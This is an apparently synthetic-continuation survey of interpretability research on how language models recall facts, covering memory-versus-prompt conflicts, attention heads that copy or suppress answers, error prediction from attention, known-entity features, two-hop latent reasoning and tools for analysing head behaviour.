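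In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on 31 models and added questions about athletes, authors, companies and languages. Larger models again relied more on memory, though the trend varied between model families. A country's frequency had an effect in only 17 of the 31 models, and had none in Qwen3-32B, the largest. The effect may be missing because models trained on much more text store even rare capitals well. But most of these models' training data is private, so the team estimated frequency from general word counts, which could hide a real effect.

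The wording that followed the false statement mattered more than either factor. Qwen3-14B never preferred the real capital when the prompt continued with a question, but it did so 71% of the time when the prompt continued with "The capital of Poland is" and 95% of the time with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". A percentage from a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how much a model relies on its prompt.

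A model can also follow a false prompt without overriding a memory. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test even without a false statement, so they had no memory to override. Small models may copy a word without using the sentence around it. When Fouilhé and colleagues changed the statement to "The capital of Poland is not London", Pythia-12B's preference for the false city fell by 42 percentage points, while Pythia-160M's barely changed.

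### Scaling one head

Yu and colleagues used direct logit attribution to find heads that raised one city's logit more than the other's. They called a head that favoured the real capital a memory head and one that favoured the city in the prompt an in-context head. They then multiplied the value vectors of a single head by a factor α:

output(i) = Σⱼ weight(i, j) × O (α V xⱼ)

A factor of 1 leaves the head's output unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative factor reverses it. Setting the factor α to −0.7 for head 15.7 of Pythia-1.4b raised the share of answers that gave the city named in the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut the share that gave the real capital from 43% to 4%. The change worked about equally well for common and rare countries.

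This is strong control from one head out of 384, but the intervention goes further than an ablation. With a negative factor, the head pushes against answers it normally supports, so the result doesn't show that the model would answer "London" if the head were merely absent. The prompt's city gained 60 points, but the real capital started with only 43, so some of the gain must have come from prompts where the model had originally named neither city.

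Getting the model to give the true answer was harder. Scaling the memory head up raised the share of answers naming the real capital to only 50%, and scaling an in-context head down had a similarly small effect. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, because MLP layers also supply facts.

Head 15.7 seems to specialise in geography. When converted into words, the main directions its OV circuit writes are mostly place names and related terms, much like the output of some subject heads in Pythia-2.8b. When the team applied the same scaling to CounterFact, which covers many other kinds of facts, the model gave fewer true answers, fewer answers from the prompt, and more answers that were neither. The head is therefore unlikely to be a general switch between memory and prompt.

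### Heads that suppress the false answer

In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) traced the true and false answers through GPT-2 Small on 10,000 CounterFact prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model gave the true answer every time without the false statement, but when it was included, the false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of cases.

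With the logit lens, they found that in early layers the true answer, "Apple", was most visible at the subject, "iPhone", where the first MLP layer roughly doubled its average logit. The false answer, "Google", was most visible at its own position in the prompt. At the last position, the logits of both answers rose through the layers, and the false answer's logit became the higher of the two after about layer 5. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLP layers did.

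Heads 9.6 and 9.9, which copy "Mary" in the name task, accounted for 65% of layer 9's contribution to the false answer's lead. Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative heads from the name task, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total reduction of that lead. Removing these two negative heads lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

The heads that favoured "Apple" mostly attended to "Google", just like the heads that copied it, but their OV circuits had a different effect. A copying head that attends to "Google" raises the logit of "Google", while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lowered the false answer's logit by an average of 1.13 and 1.05 respectively. Suppose that without these two heads "Google" has a logit of 16 and "Apple" has 15. Together they lower "Google" to about 13.8, so "Apple" has the higher logit even though neither head raised it.

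Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by 5, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9b, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Increasing attention to "Google" thus made the model more likely to answer "Apple", the opposite of what one would expect from an attention map.

Because the team changed the attention weights after the softmax, each altered head's weights summed to more than one, which can't happen in an ordinary run. The experiment shows that the suppression can decide the answer when amplified, though it rarely did in the unmodified GPT-2 Small.

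The two studies reach different conclusions about how easily a model can be steered towards the truth. Ortu and colleagues suggest this may be because they covered a wider range of topics, used different prompts and intervened more precisely. The heads also differ, since scaling up one that promotes place names still leaves "London" in competition with "Warsaw", while a suppressing head acts directly on the word the prompt supplied.

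### Do memory heads and context heads exist?

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) treats memory heads and context heads as separate groups in the later layers, which conflict when their information is combined. Its method removes one group so that the model relies more on the other, and it reports increases of 44.0% in the use of memory and 38.5% in the use of the prompt.

Li, Chen and Tong challenged this division in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025). They removed heads one at a time and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed, first with a single false sentence and then with a longer, coherent passage supporting the false claim. Half of the heads that ranked highest as context heads with the single sentence acted as memory heads with the passage. Both tests used the same kind of false claim, so a head's role depended on what earlier layers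 had passed to it. Fouilhé and colleagues report that the effects of several interventions in the same study were not always additive.

The suppressing heads in GPT-2 Small suggest how such a reversal could happen. They suppress whichever word from the prompt the model is about to repeat. After "iPhone was developed by Google", they suppress "Google", so they look like memory heads. If the first sentence had correctly named Apple, they would suppress "Apple" and seem to work against memory.

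Copying heads can serve both sources as well, like the general copying head 10.0 that Lv and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small.

Other studies do find some separation:

- *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) compared tasks that require stored knowledge with tasks that require understanding the prompt. In every model tested except one, Mamba-1.4b, the most important heads for the two kinds of task were largely different.
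- *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) found different circuits for answers taken from a supplied text and answers from memory. A small set of heads in the first circuit also pointed to the part of the text that contained the answer.
- *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined models that process images and text. When an image contradicted common knowledge, a few upper-layer heads settled the conflict. Attention generally favoured the image, and MLP layers favoured memory.

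These findings are compatible with heads that change roles. Reading a paragraph and recalling a capital are different tasks, so a model could use mostly different heads for them and still have some heads whose effect reverses when the prompt conflicts with a stored fact. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) proposes another group, "entrainment heads", which may process information from the prompt even without a conflict. The terms "memory head" and "context head" are therefore safest as descriptions of what a head does on a particular set of prompts.

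### Less attention to unfamiliar subjects

A prompt about an obscure basketball player may contain no competing answer. In *Attention Satisfies*, Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model's attention to the subject can predict that its answer will be wrong. They tested Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts, including "Tell me the year the basketball player Michael Jordan was born in".

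They recorded how much attention every head at the last position paid to the subject. If a name had several tokens, they used the highest weight, since the last token isn't always the most informative one. For "Kelly Oubre Jr.", for example, most of the attention went to "Oubre". They then trained a simple classifier on these weights:

P(answer is correct) = σ(w · A + b)

Here A is the list of attention weights (5,120 of them in the largest model), w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The method is called SAT Probe, for constraint satisfaction, because it treats the subject as a constraint the answer has to meet.

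They compared it with the model's confidence, which is the probability it assigned to its own answer, and with the subject's popularity, measured by the number of sites linked from its Wikidata page. The table gives AUROC scores for the largest model. AUROC is the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Question | Correct answers | Attention | Confidence | Popularity | Attention and confidence |
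|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's year of birth | 66% | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Team's founding year | 38% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Film's director | 86% | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Song's performer | 44% | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Person's citizenship | 69% | 0.78 | 0.58 | – | 0.70 |
| Company's headquarters | 66% | 0.74 | 0.74 | – | 0.77 |
| Person's mother tongue | 46% | 0.98 | 0.82 | – | 0.97 |

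Attention carries information about errors, but confidence, which can be measured without access to the model's heads, did better on four of the seven questions. Combining the two usually helped.

A subject's fame explains part of the classifier's result, and how much depends on the question. The attention weights predicted a player's popularity well, with a rank correlation of at least 0.65 in all three models. But they also predicted errors better than popularity did, by a wide margin for films and songs and by almost nothing for teams.

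Heads that attend to the subject but write little are a smaller worry here, because Yuksekgonul and colleagues also trained the classifier on the size of what each head wrote after reading the subject, and the scores hardly changed. But they didn't alter the attention to see whether the answers changed, so weak attention could cause an error or just accompany it. For example, if the vector at an obscure name contains no birth year, stronger attention to that name won't supply one.

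A warning based on attention might also flag correct answers that come from shortcuts, since these depend much less on attention to the subject.

### Features for known and unknown subjects

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied why attention heads attend less to unfamiliar names. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if all its answers were wrong, and left out the cases in between.

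They took sparse autoencoder features at the last subject token and scored each one by how well it separated the two groups:

separation = share of known subjects that activate it − share of unknown subjects that activate it

They reversed the subtraction to find features for unknown subjects. To find general features, they ranked each feature by its lowest score across the four kinds of subject and picked those that ranked highest. The best ones were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, a feature for known subjects was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and a feature for unknown subjects was active on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and the invented song "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, features for unknown subjects were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

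The team then changed these features by adding a feature's direction d to the vector x at the subject:

new x = x + α d

In Gemma 2 2B, two heads that extract facts, 18.5 and 20.3, normally attend more to known subjects than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-subject feature reduced their attention even when the subject was known, and adding the known-subject feature increased it. The experiment compared these effects with those of adding random directions of the same size. The features probably affect the heads' attention through key composition.

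This may partly explain why wrong answers came with weak attention in Llama-2. Adding a feature shows that it can change attention, but the feature's ordinary activity might account for only some of the difference between known and unknown names. Adding unknown-subject features also had subtler effects on attention in Gemma 2 9B.

The team found these features in the version of Gemma 2 2B without chat training, but the same features also affected whether the chat version declined to answer. The team added each feature at the subject and at the tokens that end the user's instruction, then counted refusals on 100 questions about unknown subjects. Adding the unknown-subject feature made the model refuse almost every time. Preventing every layer from writing along that feature's direction made refusals much rarer, which is better evidence that the model normally uses the feature than the effect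 of adding it.

In one example, the model correctly declined to give facts about an invented player, Wilson Brown, but adding the known-subject feature made it fabricate them. Adding the unknown-subject feature made it refuse a question about a famous player. On average, though, adding the known-subject feature reduced refusals only slightly. The additions were also about twice the length of the original vector, so they show what the features can do at high strength more than what they do in ordinary use.

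The features had much less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. When asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the features shifted its answers in the expected direction, but the known-subject feature had only a slight effect.

### Using these signals to catch errors

An AUROC score doesn't measure how many errors a warning would catch. Llama-2 70B got 34% of the players' birth years wrong. Of the fifth of its answers that the attention classifier rated least reliable, 73% were wrong, compared with 6% of the fifth rated most reliable. Withholding the least reliable fifth would stop about 43% of the errors, but it would also withhold some correct answers, about 5% of all answers. Ranking the answers by confidence would catch more errors on this question, since 88% of the least confident fifth were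 wrong.

Attention has two advantages over confidence for predicting errors. It is available before the model finishes its computation, and in the two smaller Llama-2 models, Yuksekgonul and colleagues could often predict failures from the first half of the layers without losing accuracy. Attention can also show which part of a request failed, whereas confidence gives one number for the whole answer. When the largest model was asked for a book by a given author from a given period, its attention predicted errors about the author with a score of 0.85 and errors about the date with a score of 0.82.

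A single classifier trained on all seven kinds of question worked nearly as well as separate ones in many cases, although on birth years in the largest model it scored 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the separate classifier. It was tested only on new questions of the same seven kinds, so the result doesn't show that it would work on other kinds of fact.

Ferrando and colleagues found another possible warning of errors in the chat model Gemma 2B. One feature, measured just before the model began to answer, was more active before wrong answers than before correct ones and scored 0.73. In ordinary text, this feature responds to statements that something is unknown or undisclosed, such as the cause of a fire. The test left out questions the model refused to answer, so it covered only errors that refusal hadn't prevented.

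These methods look for unfamiliar subjects or for patterns that accompany mistakes. They don't detect lies, which would require the model to represent one answer as true and give another. They might miss the error in the Poland prompt because Poland is a familiar subject. A model that answers "London" could recognise Poland, attend to it strongly and still repeat the false city from the prompt.

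## Two facts in one sentence: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Completing "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" takes two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Researchers call each lookup a hop, and they call Texas, which links the two facts, the bridge entity. A model that reasons in writing can write "Texas" first, which leaves only one lookup. If it has to answer immediately, it must go through Texas internally or reach "Austin" some other way.

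The internal route is difficult because a transformer uses each layer only once per position, in a fixed order. When a prompt names Texas, early and middle MLP layers can add "Austin" to the vector at that word. The Dallas prompt doesn't name Texas, so the vector at "Dallas" may already have passed those layers by the time it contains "Texas". A later layer then has to supply "Austin". Some probably can, since Hochman and colleagues found that later layers could often load a fact when an intervention made them do so. If the model writes "Texas" first, it avoids the problem because the new token starts again at the first layer.

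### The path through Texas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the Dallas prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which completes it correctly. They used an attribution graph, a map of the features that contributed to one answer and of how strongly each feature acted on later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build such a graph:

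1. Train a substitute for the model's MLP layers, made of features that are rarely active and often stand for recognisable concepts. The substitute for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt with the model's own attention patterns held fixed, and add a correction wherever the substitute's output differs from the original.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later feature and to the candidate answers.
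4. Remove the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the graph's nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

With the attention patterns fixed, each connection is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = activity of s × weight from s to t

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas features and this group together promote "Austin", much as subject heads and relation heads in Pythia jointly promote the right answer. The Dallas features also connect directly to those that promote "Austin", perhaps because texts often mention the two cities together. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku does reason in two steps but also uses this shortcut.

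They then tested the graph by changing features in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the group that promotes capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

In the most direct test, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Haiku then answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so the shortcut should still have favoured "Austin", but the new middle step outweighed it. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed a stronger activation to change the answer.

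The swap is good evidence that Haiku can choose a capital by way of the state. It doesn't show how much each route contributes to the ordinary prediction, because the team suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graph shows what heads carried between words but not why they attended to those words. It covers each head's OV circuit and leaves out its QK circuit. If the word "capital" helped a head at the end of the prompt find the position that held "Texas", the graph would not show that.

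Ameisen and colleagues suspect that this also happened when a model abbreviated "The National Digital Analytics Group". In the graph, "National" has almost no influence on the letters after the initial N, and they think the word acts mainly through attention patterns. Kamath and colleagues later added explanations of attention scores to these graphs.

The substitute features are another source of error. When run without corrections, the best substitute for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. The corrections make the outputs match exactly on the prompt under study, but the two models could still reach that output differently. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose the Dallas prompt from these successes. The Dallas example shows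 that a two-step route exists in one model, but not how common such routes are.

### Where the first answer appears

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, searched for the same sequence in six open models. They built 82,020 prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped a prompt if the model still gave the answer when part of the prompt was removed, for example "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They would likewise drop the Dallas prompt for a model that completes "The capital of Dallas is" with "Austin".

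They inserted each vector into a separate prompt, as Hochman and colleagues did for full names, to see whether the model would name John Lennon. This method, called Patchscopes, can work in early layers where the logit lens shows nothing useful.

On prompts the models answered correctly, Biran and colleagues recovered the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 46% to 75% of cases and the final answer at the last position in 71% to 86%. The table shows the average layer at which each first appeared. Its last two columns show the results of a repair experiment on prompts the models got wrong.

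| Model | Total layers | Bridge entity at "Imagine" | Answer at last position | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
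| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at the end of the prompt. In 78% to 97% of the correct cases, at least one of three tests, including attention knockout, detected important information moving between these positions, mostly in the middle layers.

The order is less clear at the last position. In three of the six models, John Lennon became readable there later, on average, than Yoko Ono. These averages cover different sets of prompts, so they don't show the order for any one prompt, but some answers may not depend on the bridge entity reaching the last position. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions more generally whether the hops follow the order of the layers.

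MLP layers also seem to play a larger part here than in one-step recall. In all six models, MLP layers at the last position promoted the predicted token more often than attention did. In Llama 2 13B, for example, they did so in 68.5% of correct cases, compared with 28.8% for attention. Geva and colleagues found the reverse on one-step prompts in GPT-2 XL. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but the result is consistent with a second lookup at the end of the prompt.

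### Sending a vector back to an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues studied failures on prompts where the model could recall each fact separately but couldn't combine them. The bridge entity was still readable at "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of these cases, so the first lookup had often succeeded. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared later than on correctly answered prompts, most clearly in Llama 3 8B (layer 11.9 instead of 8.9). Biran and colleagues suspected that the remaining layers didn't contain the knowledge needed for the second hop.

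To test this, they saved the vector at one position in a later layer, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the vector at the same position in an earlier layer. This operation, called back-patching, sends the vector through some layers a second time without adding any information from outside the model. It fixed 32% to 66% of the failures.

Those figures are generous, because a failure counted as repaired if any combination of source and target layer produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such combinations, and some could succeed by luck. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical fix, since nobody knows in advance which layers to use for a given prompt. But the pattern of successes supports their explanation. At the last position in Llama 2 13B, back-patching worked best from upper layers into lower ones, which gives the vector access to knowledge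 in layers it had already passed.

### How often models use the two-step route

A model can have a two-step route but rely mostly on something else. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) measured how often the route has an effect, even when it doesn't determine the answer. They tested three Llama 2 models on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", whose bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

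For the first hop, they used the logit lens to check whether "the singer of 'Superstition'" made Stevie Wonder's name more probable than an altered description did. One alteration changed the song to "Thriller", to rule out an increase caused by the word "singer" alone. The other kept the song but changed "the singer" to "a plagiarist", in case the song title alone was enough.

To test the second hop, they shifted the vector slightly in the direction that most increased the probability of Stevie Wonder's name, then checked whether the model's predictions became more like those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

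| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, different song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
| First hop, different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

The 7B model passed both tests on 46% of prompts when the song changed and on 38% when the relation changed, compared with 25% by chance. Even a tiny increase counted as a pass, so passing doesn't show that the model reached its answer through an intermediate entity such as Stevie Wonder. The tests also don't rule out that a shortcut determines the answer while the two-step route has a smaller effect.

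Results varied widely around these averages, depending on the kind of question. With the song-type substitution, 12 of the 52 types passed both tests in the 70B model more than 64% of the time, the threshold Yang and colleagues use for strong evidence. Larger models were better at the first hop but not the second, as we would expect if the difficulty lies in using the bridge entity rather than finding it.

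### Facts that the upper layers can't look up

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found one way a model can learn two facts but fail to combine them. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-step questions. The model later answered new two-step questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

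The lower layers had found the bridge entity in both cases, but the upper layers had learned different things. When a question involves a single fact, the lower layers already produce the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into an output. This doesn't train the upper layers to look up another fact about a bridge entity.

Zhang and colleagues fixed this by making the top four layers share their weights with the bottom four, so the model in effect runs the same four layers twice. The modified model could answer all the kinds of two-step question that the original had failed. Back-patching gives an ordinary model a similar second pass, but it is applied only after training.

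*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports a similar limit in larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. After further training on invented facts, the models couldn't combine two invented facts but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. The real fact may have appeared in many two-step contexts during the original training, while the invented facts had not.

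### Two-step recall in 2026

Recent open models still combine facts from memory unreliably. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron with written reasoning switched off, on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. They used a question only if the model knew every fact in it separately. They also excluded chains of facts in which Wikidata directly linked non-neighbouring entities, which removes some shortcuts. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-step questions correctly, and at most 12% of those with four or more steps.

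The same models answered every two-step question correctly when the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, among 16 irrelevant chains. One likely reason is that attention can fetch the second fact from where it appears in the prompt, so the model doesn't need another copy in its upper layers. But supplying the information isn't always enough. When given a random network as a list of connections, the models could almost always name a direct neighbour of a point, but they named a point two steps away only 9% to 40% of the time.

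Smaller models struggle even with simple facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models with up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, then gave them three people's birth years and three statements of the form "X was born in the same year as Y", where Y was one of those people. Most models scored close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. The largest transformers reached about 50%, but they lost most of that advantage when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text.

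In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) found that closed models had improved greatly over earlier generations. The questions combine facts that rarely occur together, such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, and always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of three-step questions correctly, but every model was at or near chance on four steps. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that hidden reasoning raised its score.

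The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were measured with filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question. Without it, Gemini's two-step score fell from 60% to 46% and Opus 4's from 31% to 17%. Filler gives the model more positions to work at but no more layers, so the improvement suggests that a shortage of layers isn't the only obstacle to two-step recall.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity after initial training, and some changes in architecture, to better reasoning without written steps. Two-step recall may therefore keep improving as models get better at predicting text, even if they still use each layer only once.

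## What the same heads do on ordinary text

Researchers named most of the heads described so far after the prompts used to find them. The name movers in GPT-2 Small, for example, got their name from sentences about people like Mary and John. Such sentences make up a tiny part of the text a model processes, and the same heads run on all of it. Kamath and colleagues label heads by their role on the prompt under study, and say they don't generally expect that role to be the only one those heads play.

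### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath and colleagues explained why heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku attend to "Sally" by writing an attention score as a sum over pairs of features. They call this method QK attribution, and it supplies the part of the explanation that attribution graphs leave out. With each feature written as a direction f multiplied by its activity, the sum is:

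score(i, j) = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ × (Q fₘ) · (K fₙ) / √d + other terms

Here aₘ is the activity of feature m at the head's current position, and bₙ is the activity of feature n at the position it can read. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, and the other terms come from a constant offset and from what the autoencoder doesn't capture.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives the same expansion and separates the part that depends only on the weights, (Q fₘ) · (K fₙ) / √d, from the activities, which depend on the text. A head therefore has a fixed preference for every pair of features, but a preference affects the score only when both features are active. If a head's preference for a pair is 0.5 and the two features have activities of 2 and 3, the pair adds 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 3 to the score, which multiplies the weight on that position by about 20 relative to the others. In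 practice few pairs may matter. In an example from *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), one pair was much stronger than all the rest.

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to a French prompt, "Le contraire de 'petit' est", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand" (the opposite of "small" is "big"). A limited group of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Features for opposites on the query side and features for adjectives on the key side help direct these heads' attention. When they suppressed the query-side features for opposites, "grand" became much less likely and the model began to predict words close in meaning to "petit", such as "faible" (weak). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect.

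This resembles the selection that researchers looked for in factual recall. The relation, "the opposite of", affects whether the heads attend to "petit", and their OV circuits then apply the relation. Most subject heads in Pythia, however, seemed to extract the same attributes regardless of the question. The French example shows that selection can happen in a large model, though for a relation between words rather than a fact about the world.

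QK attribution explains attention scores, but the softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. A head may attend to "petit" because that word's score is high or because all the alternatives' scores are low. The method also calculates the alternatives' scores, but researchers still have to look through them by hand to find the ones that matter.

In another example from the same study, Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and others do so when they don't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads showed the expected attention when the model checked whether 18 + 5 = 23, so they may check whether two things fit together, whatever the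 subject. For the banana question, the team had expected the model to recall "yellow" first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

### One head with three jobs

In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool for seeing what heads do on a wide range of text. It displays a head's attention on many passages, applies QK attribution to any pair of words, and analyzes the OV circuit in a similar way. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, soon offered it for other models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, report that Neuronpedia's version covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

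One early-layer head was already known for measuring the width of a line of text, which it does by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also does two unrelated things:

- It joins the parts of a year. Haiku splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1".
- It joins the parts of a long word. In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret".

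Luger and colleagues then checked whether these cases also differ inside the head. They collected the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens where it wrote most strongly, and projected each set onto the few directions along which it varied most. The three jobs formed separate clusters in all three sets. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it does several unrelated jobs on different inputs. A stricter test would be to build three heads that each do one job and check that together they reproduce the original. Nobody has yet done this for this head.

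When the team tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. This cutoff was unexpected, because the tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 in the same way and the features in individual examples gave no reason to expect an exception. The team doesn't explain it.

An attention head can separate its functions more easily than a single MLP neuron can. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies. A head can write about years along one direction and about line breaks along another, and later layers can read the two separately. But ablating a head removes all its functions at once. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a drop in performance then shows that the head matters, but not which of its functions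 mattered.

### Rhymes and answers

Other heads have one recognisable function, but it is broader than their names suggest. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. Luger and colleagues found a head in the Haiku model that does this with rhymes as well as ordinary repetitions. In a poem where one line ends in "dream" and a later one in "gleam", the head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before.

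QK attribution showed that a query-side feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a key-side feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then copies the line break, as it would in literal induction. This is fuzzy induction, and only the match that determines where the head attends is fuzzy. Other heads of this kind match words across languages, opposites, or first items in different lists. They are more common in the middle layers, while early induction heads often match exact tokens. Searches that count only exact repetitions will miss much of what these heads do.

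A head that earlier work had linked to multiple-choice questions was harder to describe. On these questions, a query-side feature for being about to give an answer matches a key-side "correct answer" feature, and the head copies that answer's label. But none of the texts on which the head was most active were multiple-choice questions. Some asked for the sentiment of a passage, and others were conversations between two speakers.

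In each case that Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit copied something from the word the head attended to. The QK circuit matched a key-side feature marking content as relevant with a query-side feature indicating that the model was about to produce such content. These features differed from case to case, and a multiple-choice feature on the query side was never active together with the sentiment feature on the key side, so it remained unclear whether the head does one job or many similar ones.

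The researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key weights and looked for other features that those weights mapped to nearly the same direction. The closest ones also marked relevant content, but in other contexts. These features were almost perpendicular to one another in the running vector, so the head's own weights align them. When the researchers did the same with a year feature in the line-width head, the closest features were all about years, as one would expect if that head handles its tasks separately.

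Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer head has one broad function, helping the model repeat something from earlier in the text by identifying what the model is about to mention. They aren't fully convinced, because they looked at only a handful of examples. The description is also too loose to test well, since it's hard to say what text would count against it.

### Countries and foreign cities

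The head most directly involved in facts about places attends mainly to and from place names, along with some names of people and sports teams. Its attention in ordinary text was puzzling. It attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In a text about basketball, it attended to Jason Kidd from "Knicks" but not from "Nets", the team he is best known for.

The second example suggested that the head might avoid matching pairs, so Luger and colleagues wrote sentences in which one item didn't belong. From "Madrid", the head attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić had played for Real Madrid. From "Europe", it attended to Zambia, the only country listed that isn't in Europe.

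They then generated 185 sentences like "Paris, Lyon, Osaka, Nice and Lille are all cities in France", each placing five cities in the same country when one was foreign. At the country's name, the head attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four 98% of the time. A head that ignored where the cities were would do this about 20% of the time.

To see how this works, the team used the head's weights to compute a query vector for each country from short texts such as "The country France" and a key vector for each city from texts such as "The city Paris is well known". They subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key, leaving only what distinguishes each country or city from the others. They then compared the resulting vectors using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.

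| Comparison | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, before the head's weights | +0.17 |
| Country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
| Country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

France and Paris have somewhat similar representations in the running vector. The head's Q and K matrices reverse this similarity, so the query from "France" lowers the score of "Paris" and leaves the score of "Osaka" almost unchanged. After the softmax, "Osaka" gets more of the attention. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

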